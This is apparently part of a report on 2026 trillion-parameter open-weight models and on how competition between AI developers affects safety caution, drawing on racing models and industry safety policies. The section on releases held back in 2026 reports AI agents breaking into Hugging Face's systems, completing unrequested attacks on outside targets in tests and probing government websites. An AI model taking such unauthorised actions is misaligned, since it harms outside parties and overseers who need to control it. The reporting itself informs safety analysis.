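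Alibaba promised to release the weights the following week and did, but without all the capabilities it had announced. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the downloadable version handles only text and accepts shorter inputs than the service does.

A closed model from 2021 had more total parameters than any of these. According to TMTPost, Alibaba announced the ten-trillion-parameter M6 in November of that year. Alibaba trained it on 512 GPUs in ten days, using about 1 percent of the energy GPT-3 needed, and TMTPost considers it weaker than today's small open models. M6 had so many parameters because it was extremely sparse, like Google's Switch-C from earlier in 2021.

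### Why developers state the size again

A developer that plans to publish its weights has little reason to hide the parameter count, since anyone who downloads them can work it out. Customers also need the count to know how much memory the model requires. Amazon's Ergo takes up 2.22 terabytes at two bytes per parameter and 626 gigabytes in the most compressed format, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. The whole model must fit in memory, even though each token uses only a twentieth of it.

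This explains why the number appears in model cards but not why it appears in headlines. Alibaba also disclosed that Qwen3-Max had about a trillion parameters, although it kept those weights private. TMTPost offers another reason: size is the most intuitive measure of a model and the hardest to fake. But size is hard to fake only once the weights are public. Before then, even well-informed outsiders can be far off. Between K3's launch and the release of its weights, one published estimate put its active parameters at 50 billion. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model, lists 104 billion.

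The mixture-of-experts design also makes a high total affordable. *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial technical summary based on the model's configuration file, explains how DeepSeek got from 671 billion parameters in the previous generation to 1.6 trillion. The new model kept the same number of layers and the same width. DeepSeek raised the number of experts in each layer from 256 to 384 and their inner width from 2,048 to 3,072. Each change multiplies the experts' parameters by 1.5, so together they give

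1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as many,

which accounts for most of the increase. Active parameters rose only from 37 billion to 49 billion.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the formula in the first section, this took at least

6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters on the same text as DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have taken about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, 33 times as many as V4-Pro took. V4-Pro does less than a third as much computation per token as GPT-3, a dense model, but its training took about 30 times as much compute because DeepSeek used more than 100 times as much text.

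TMTPost goes further, claiming that a model's cost doesn't depend on its total size at all, so a developer could triple the total and pay the same for each token. That is roughly right for arithmetic operations, but a larger total needs more memory and therefore more GPUs. In practice, developers have also not held active parameters constant.

| From one generation to the next | Total parameters | Active parameters |
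|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 to V4-Pro | 2.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Mistral Large 3 to Large 4 | 1.6 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |

Most of the parameters that DeepSeek and Mistral added to their models required little extra computation per token. Moonshot increased active parameters faster than total parameters, so K3 needs more than three times as much computation per token as K2. If Moonshot had wanted only a size record, it could have added experts and kept K2's 32 billion active parameters.

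### Three explanations for the Chinese models

Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes Chinese developers as trying to narrow the gap with American rivals, helped by lower costs and investor interest. The article appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns. Chang also cites a report in which the brokerage Donghai Securities said Chinese developers were moving to trillion-parameter designs that can read a million tokens at once and run on Chinese chips.

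Lower costs explain how developers could afford such models, but they aren't limited to China. The French company Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 on about 3,800 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs over roughly two months. TMTPost puts the rent for such a GPU at $2,000 to $3,000 a month, so the run would have cost $15 million to $23 million at rental prices. Mistral used its own data centres, and the estimate excludes staff, data and failed experiments, but it is less than 1 percent of the 3 billion euros Mistral had raised the month before.

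A shortage of chips may still have made sparse models especially attractive in China, because they can have more parameters for the same amount of computation. The four Chinese models with known figures activate between 3.1 and 4.0 percent of their parameters, while Mistral's and Amazon's activate about 5 percent. This difference fits the explanation, but six models are too few to establish it, and the developers may have had other engineering reasons.

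It is harder to test whether a model's size attracts investors. Investors who fund a company after it announces a very large model may be responding to the size, the test scores or the sales. Mistral's funding came before its announcement, and the company presented Large 4 as the first milestone under the new investment. The money paid for the model, and nothing suggests that the parameter count attracted it. Showing that Chinese developers chose large total parameter counts to please investors would require evidence from the companies or the investors.

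Chinese developers may want to catch up with American companies, but they can't tell whether they have matched them in size, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models. The known gap is in ability. TMTPost reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on attacks against a simulated company network in July 2026, and found them about four to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A developer that is behind has good reason to build a larger model if it expects that model to be better.

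Chang connects the Chinese push with American export controls, after which Anthropic suspended worldwide access to Fable and its sister model Mythos in June 2026. Those controls may have increased demand for models that no foreign government can switch off. They can't explain why Chinese developers began building at this scale, because K2, Qwen3-Max and V4-Pro had already been released. Alibaba's announcement of Qwen3.8-Max says the design balances scale against the cost and speed of running the model, and doesn't mention American rivals.

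### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo

Mistral introduced Large 4 on 6 October 2026 as a preview available to customers through its service. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that the technical documentation listed 1.05 trillion total parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral (2025) had released Large 3 ten months earlier with 675 billion total parameters, 41 billion of them active.

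Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities, Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. It published them two days later than planned, on 29 October, but according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, it had publicly promised them by the end of the month.

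Mistral spent the three weeks after the preview training the model further, so the published weights differed from the preview's. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model card now listed about 52 billion active parameters. Further training doesn't normally add parameters, so the extra 3 billion probably come from a different way of counting.

Mistral nicknamed the model "Le Chonk". Its executives told Franzen that the name was a deliberate nod to people who had been hoping Mistral would build a massive model. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer saw publicity value in size. It does not show that Mistral chose to go past a trillion parameters for publicity, since the company could have planned a large model on technical grounds and picked the nickname afterwards.

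Mistral also limited its quality claims by region, saying at the preview that Large 4 significantly outperformed other open-weight models from Europe and the United States. When it released the weights, it claimed the highest score among Western open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but acknowledged in the model card that Chinese open-weight models scored higher.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December at its annual cloud conference. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) reports that Amazon presented it partly as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, because customers feared that new rules might block those models or force companies to disclose that they used them. The Chinese competitors probably did not influence the release date, since the conference takes place every year. Amazon also says in an announcement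 reproduced by eTeknix that it built the infrastructure for Ergo over 11 months, so the project must have begun by about January 2026, before V4-Pro, K3 or Large 4 came out.

Both companies attach conditions to the models they call "open". Ergo's licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, and offering Large 4 to others as a service requires a separate licence from Mistral. DeepSeek's licence for V4 has no such limit.

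K2, Large 4 and Ergo all have between 1.04 and 1.1 trillion parameters. There is little engineering reason to expect a model with 1.05 trillion parameters to work better than one with 0.95 trillion, but only the larger one qualifies for a headline about trillion-parameter models, so the developers may have aimed for one trillion. The clustering is weaker evidence of this than it appears, because a list of trillion-parameter models leaves out any that ended up just below the threshold.

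### Sizes claimed for closed and unfinished models

The largest parameter counts announced in 2026 are for models whose weights nobody outside the developer can inspect. Elon Musk said that his company xAI was training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, either of which would be more than twice the size of K3. A developer may stop a training run, change the design or release a smaller model instead, so his statement doesn't establish a size record for trained or released models.

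Musk also gave sizes for Anthropic's models, but his figures and those from other outsiders are unconfirmed. Chang writes that Mythos and Fable are estimated to have trillions of parameters, and TMTPost puts Mythos 5 at almost 8 trillion. TMTPost's figure deserves little weight because the article at one point misattributes Mythos 5 to OpenAI.

TMTPost also repeats a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters. Later in the article, it treats the figure as OpenAI's own announcement and infers that the company wanted to declare size the decisive measure and itself the leader. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about three weeks later, and the figure remains unconfirmed.

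### Size and test scores

In autumn 2026, after Artificial Analysis had revised its Intelligence Index, reported scores for open-weight models included 46.3 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 44 for Kimi K3 and 38 for Mistral Large 4. K3 outscored Large 4 with 2.7 times as many total parameters and about twice as many active ones. Chang counts Xiaomi among the developers with trillion-parameter models. If MiMo-V2.6-Pro is close to that size, it outscored K3 with less than half as many total parameters.

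Three scores can't show much about size in general. If size had no effect, their scores would still rank the three models in order of size one time in six. The companies also used different training text, methods and amounts of compute. The scores can only rule out the claim that a larger model always scores higher, and even that depends on MiMo's exact size.

The same models ranked in a different order on other tests. Mistral's announcement of the weights included results on two tests run by Artificial Analysis.

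| Model | Cyber Index | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | 21% |

The Cyber Index measures how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs security flaws, and Terminal-Bench tests programming through a computer's command line. K3, the largest of these models with a known size, came last on Terminal-Bench and third on the Cyber Index. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led on the Cyber Index, and the April version in the same line had 284 billion parameters. Mistral chose which results to publish and had just trained Large 4 further for programming and security, so the table probably favors Large 4. The table is still fair evidence that a model with far fewer total parameters can outperform a larger one on a particular kind of task.

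Large 4 scored 28 percent on Terminal-Bench in preview and 41 percent on release, with the same total number of parameters. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the gain to three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Mistral measured the preview's score itself, so the two tests may have differed slightly. The 13-point gain is larger than the gap between Large 4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

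DeepSeek's models allow a better test of the effect of size, because DeepSeek trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro as a pair, each on more than 32 trillion tokens. It compared both with V3.2 before the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

| Test | V3.2, 671 billion total, 37 billion active | V4-Flash, 284 billion total, 13 billion active | V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion total, 49 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
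| MMLU | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MultiLoKo, local knowledge in many languages | 38.7 | 42.2 | 51.1 |

V4-Flash beat V3.2 on all three tests with less than half the total parameters and about a third of the active parameters, so better design and training outweighed a large difference in size between generations. Within the same generation, the larger V4-Pro beat V4-Flash on all three tests. It led by only 1.4 points on MMLU, where both were already close to the top, and by 8.9 points on MultiLoKo, which depends on knowing many obscure facts. This agrees with Li's finding that factual knowledge is the ability most closely tied to size.

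V4-Pro also has 3.8 times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, so some of its advantage must come from computation rather than storage. To separate the two effects, DeepSeek would have to train a third model with V4-Pro's total parameter count and V4-Flash's active count.

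## What rivals' releases do to caution: models of racing and the record since 2023

A developer that expects a rival to launch soon can save time by testing its own model less. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this happens, because companies seldom disclose which tests they skipped. Theorists have worked out when competitors have reason to cut back on safety, and economists have measured a similar effect in biology. Since 2023, AI developers have written rules about what they will do if a rival is less careful, and in 2026 several postponed releases while competitors kept launching.

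### A race in which care costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and its AI then either works or causes a disaster. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
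- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- µ is the importance of capability. If µ is high, ability mostly decides the race. If it is low, a team can overtake abler rivals by cutting precautions.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

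Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e / µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

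s = µ / (e × n),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose s = 2/5 and face a 60 percent risk. The table adds the results for better-informed teams, calculated from the model's other formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
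|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The danger rises with the number of teams in every column. If no team knows any capability, even its own, a team in a crowded field would rarely win even if it kept its precautions, so it loses little by cutting them. If every team knows every capability, the leader's closest rival is usually nearer when there are more teams. The average gap between the top two is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

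More teams can lower the risk, however, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. These percentages are not forecasts, because there is no established way to measure µ or e for real companies.

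### Why knowing a rival's strength can add to the danger

Suppose two teams, Alder and Birch, have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with µ = 2 and e = 1. If each knows only its own capability, the model's formula gives Alder a safety level of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Alder wins, with a 25 percent risk of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, Birch knows it is only 0.3 behind. If Alder chose a safety level of 0.75, Birch could win by lowering its own below 0.45, and it would rather do that than let Alder succeed. Alder therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where Birch could at best tie by taking no precautions. The risk of disaster is now 70 percent.

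In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Information makes some races safer. If Birch's capability were only 0.4, Alder could see that it was far ahead and take full precautions. At high enmity, though, public information adds more risk in close races than it removes in the others, on average. When enmity and µ are both low, public information can be safer than private information, but Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is always safest.

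They do not discuss announcements of model size, but if their model applies to size records, a claim affects caution by revealing how far apart developers are. A narrow record, such as Jurassic-1's lead of less than 2 percent over GPT-3, indicates a close race, in which the leader has most reason to cut precautions. A record several times larger than the last might let the leader slow down. But parameter counts became a poor guide to ability after Chinchilla, and test scores reveal much more. On this reasoning, OpenAI did little to calm the race by hiding GPT-4's size, because it published the model's scores.

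Information may have the opposite effect if developers can respond to one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. In this model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, plausibly because neither firm can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they could not act on such knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues do note that secrecy can hinder trust between teams that need an agreement.

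### One winner and a single finish

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on Armstrong's model, describes that model as a static game in which every team decides once and the race is over. The competition between AI developers has not ended. The lead in the rankings changes often, and companies that are behind still sell their services. A developer that loses one round can try again a few months later, which makes each loss less serious than the model assumes but also renews the pressure to hurry with every launch.

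Later work has relaxed the assumption that developers decide only once. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need many rounds to reach the goal and can choose safe or unsafe development in each. The safe choice is slower and costs more. A developer that follows safety rules half the time runs half the risk of disaster. The disaster affects only the developer that took the risk, so the model fits an embarrassing chatbot failure better than a harm that spreads to the public.

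*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they also reacted to what their opponent had just done. This agrees with Armstrong's private-information case, in which weaker teams take fewer precautions. A simplified game can't show how a company with customers and regulators would act, but the results suggest that developers trying to catch up may be as much of a danger as the leader.

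### Races to publish protein structures

The best measurements of rushing come from structural biology. The Protein Data Bank is a public collection of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and similar molecules. It records how well each structure fits the experimental data, and its dates show when two teams were working on the same protein. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these records to test whether scientists do worse work when they compete to publish first.

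They studied 20,434 newly solved structures. For each one, they used facts known in advance, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite it. They then compared structures ranked near the top for predicted citations with those near the bottom. Scientists working on the promising structures were over 60 percent more likely to be in a race with another team. They also finished about two and a half months sooner, and their structures were 0.7 standard deviations worse in quality.

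Even if promising proteins are harder to solve, that does not seem to explain all of the difference in quality. Allowing for the size and complexity of the molecules reduced the difference by only about 10 percent. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map many kinds of protein and care less about being first. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, quality should have fallen just as steeply in their work, but it fell much less.

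Hill and Stein also sent a survey to just over 3,000 structural biologists, and 309 completed it. They asked some respondents to imagine that a competing team was very likely, and others to imagine that one was very unlikely.

| Comparison | Time taken | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising structures, ordinary laboratories | About 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, minus the difference found in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
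| Survey, rival team likely or unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% fewer planned checks |

The survey is the only one of these with random assignment. Over 8,000 researchers across several sciences answered the same questions, and in every field they said they would finish sooner if they expected a rival. The effect on time was large, but the effect on checks was small. The true effect on checks could be larger, because scientists may not like to admit that they would skip them.

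Other teams later replaced most of the poor structures with better ones, but this usually took a new experiment. Assuming each repetition costs $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that racing had made worse. It would have cost less for the first team to take more care.

The losers of these races kept most of the reward. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations, and a 2023 draft of the paper estimated that they were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. Armstrong's model assumes a single winner, but scientists evidently rush even when second place is worth nearly as much as first. This makes it more plausible that AI companies would rush for a lead of a few weeks.

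Hill and Stein expect rushing to lower quality where quality comes from steady work, and safety testing fits that description fairly well. But the comparison between protein structures and AI models has limits. A bad protein structure mainly wastes other scientists' time and money, and someone can replace it. A company can likewise correct a model it offers as a service, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

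### When developers can cooperate on safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask when competing companies would keep up their spending on safety. All three gave OpenAI as their affiliation, and OpenAI was still withholding the larger GPT-2 models when the paper appeared in July 2019. They use "cooperation" to mean only that companies maintain an acceptable level of care, and the companies can still compete in everything else.

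They describe four outcomes for a company. Both companies cooperate (a), it cooperates and its rival doesn't (b), the rival cooperates and it doesn't (c), or neither does (d). If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worthwhile when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Under the inequality, a company has more reason to be careful if it trusts its rival more (a higher p), gains more from joint care (a higher a), or loses less when it is careful and its rival is not (a higher b). The same is true if it gains less by exploiting a careful rival (a lower c) or suffers more when both are careless (a lower d).

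Suppose a company values the outcomes at a = 4 if both it and its rival take precautions, b = 0 if only it does, c = 3 if only its rival does, and d = 2 if neither does. It should take precautions if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above two thirds. If a regulator or customers reduced the disadvantage of being the only careful company, raising b to 1, a chance above one half would be enough. But if a larger gain from exploiting a careful rival raised c to 5, each company would do better by cutting precautions whatever the other did, although both would prefer that neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

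*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the competition to build artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and increases the risk to everyone, including the winner, while the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem. If so, a developer could have a selfish reason to slow down. Whether it does depends on how large it thinks the risks are, and companies disagree about that.

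Askell and colleagues also ask why pharmaceutical companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't all neglect safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them. Voluntary rules can help too, but some work better than others. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, perhaps because a government regulator can punish companies that ignore the inspectors.

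They acknowledge that being first may not be worth much in AI, because a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In that case there is less reason to hurry. The short leads in the rankings could support either view, since an early release brings little lasting advantage but a month's delay may lose all of it.

### Google's launch of Bard

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, just over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and a day before Microsoft presented a search engine built on OpenAI's technology. In promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. After Reuters pointed out the mistake, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to some users in the United States and Britain in March.

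When Google announced Bard, it said that trusted testers would try the chatbot first and that it would combine their comments with its own testing. The announcement did not present Bard as a reply to ChatGPT. In April 2023, Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* cited sources who said that one employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar" and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it wasn't ready. Google described the launch as a limited experiment with added safeguards.

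ChatGPT probably brought Bard's launch forward. Google had presented LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, in 2021 but kept it from general use. It changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's success, and its own staff complained of haste. The fall in the share price also shows that investors can punish a careless launch, although some may have been more worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft.

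### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what the company does before releasing a model that might cause severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI announced a new version with a clause about competitors. If another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

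OpenAI's framework also has an internal group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other developers' models, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does set one firm limit, requiring OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the highest risk level, called Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

The reasoning behind the clause resembles OpenAI's in 2019, when it reasoned that withholding GPT-2 would achieve less because other developers were making progress. However, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and it could lower standards across the industry. If every company promises only to be somewhat more careful than the least careful one, they will all lower their standards when that company does.

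More competitors also make the condition more likely to be met. Suppose OpenAI has five rivals and each has a 90 percent chance of using comparable safeguards. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five use them is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. That leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one will not, which would give OpenAI grounds to adjust its requirements.

OpenAI is not known to have announced such an adjustment. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Those reports suggest that competition can reduce testing without anyone invoking a clause, but they don't establish why the reviews became shorter. In mid-2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

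Anthropic went further in February 2026. Semafor reported that under its new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, although it had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has had an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" since version 3.0, and the appendix was still there in version 3.4 in July.

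According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Anthropic also gave a reason that has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could force the company into costly measures or a pause, which gave it an incentive not to make that declaration.

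Armstrong's model gives some support to the first argument. When capabilities are public, a leader's safety level rises with its lead, and a leader with a close rival can't take full precautions and stay ahead. But the model describes what competitors will do, and the outcome is worse for everyone than if they had all taken care. No one can check whether a pause by Anthropic would have put less careful companies in the lead. The decision Anthropic defends with this argument also protects its business.

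OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic's pledge to pause lapses whenever the race is close. If a lead of a few weeks doesn't count as significant, Anthropic would seldom have had to pause since 2024.

### Releases that companies held back in 2026

Competition probably does not always prevail over caution. At the end of September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

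Outside evidence makes this reason credible. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking skills, and OpenAI had then paused some of its training for two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested an early version of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. TNW reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on outside targets in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

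OpenAI shelved the release while its rivals were going ahead with theirs. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The decision is therefore good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch date under competitive pressure. But it doesn't show that OpenAI acted against its own interests, because customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, and American regulators were already investigating the industry. Askell and colleagues expected these market and legal pressures to restrain companies. Shelving an October release also doesn't rule out a later one.

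There is less evidence about Meta. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so it helped him argue that companies could manage the risks on their own. His explanation may well be true, but only Meta has given it, and companies also delay models that perform badly or cost too much to run.

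Mistral also held back the weights of Large 4 for about three weeks of outside testing in October, but it lost little by waiting, because customers could already use the model as a service and Mistral spent the time training it further. Still, releasing the weights was the one step the company could not undo, and a safety check is most useful before such a step.

### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

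Neither man promised to slow down alone, as Askell's analysis would predict for companies that prefer a slower race but fear being the only one to slow down. A company that wanted credit for caution without giving up much would do the same. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, which was consistent with Amodei's proposal because he had asked for a coordinated slowdown. A leading company may also gain from a slower race, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it.

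Embedded evaluators could nevertheless make coordination easier. Askell and colleagues think that companies are more likely to cooperate if they can see one another's intentions and conduct. Armstrong and colleagues warn about a different kind of information, knowledge of who is ahead. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a company completed its safety tests without telling competitors how capable its model was. But to verify an agreed pace, companies would probably have to reveal something about capability.

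OpenAI did stop some work later that month, saying it would pause training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites, so OpenAI was responding to failures of its own systems. There is no sign that it stopped because of an agreement with Anthropic.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. Reports of its contents mention no limit on how fast companies may develop or release models. Other developers kept launching large models that autumn, including Mistral in October and Amazon on 1 December.

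By November, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* had applied a model of racing to the accord. It divides the obstacles to slowing down into impatience for the benefits, harm that a company inflicts on others, and competition between companies. An agreement among rivals would mainly weaken the last of these. Even a company with no competitors would want its profits soon and might ignore some of the harm to the public, so coordination would not remove the need for regulation or liability.

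### What competition speeds up

Competition also has benefits that these models mostly leave out. Hill and Stein note that rewards for being first encourage scientists to work hard and disclose their results promptly. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which companies would rather avoid but which benefits their customers. Antitrust law protects that kind of competition, so companies that agreed to slow down together would need to show that their aim was not just to avoid competing. OpenAI's prices fell sharply between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while rivals were releasing comparable models. Cheaper computation explains part of the fall, but competition probably made OpenAI pass on more of the savings.

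Rivals also have a reason to check one another's claims, as Cohere's researchers did when they exposed private testing on Chatbot Arena. When developers compete by publishing weights, outsiders can examine the models without permission, as they could with OpenGPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2.

Results can also come out quickly without a race. The structural-genomics groups cared less about being first, yet on average they deposited their structures over a year sooner than other laboratories. Their structures were somewhat simpler, but they also saved time by not waiting until they had written a paper. Companies could similarly separate scrutiny from launch dates by giving evaluators access to unreleased models, as Amodei and Altman promised. The public would not get to use a model any sooner, but outsiders could look for dangerous behaviour while the company could still change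 or withhold the model.
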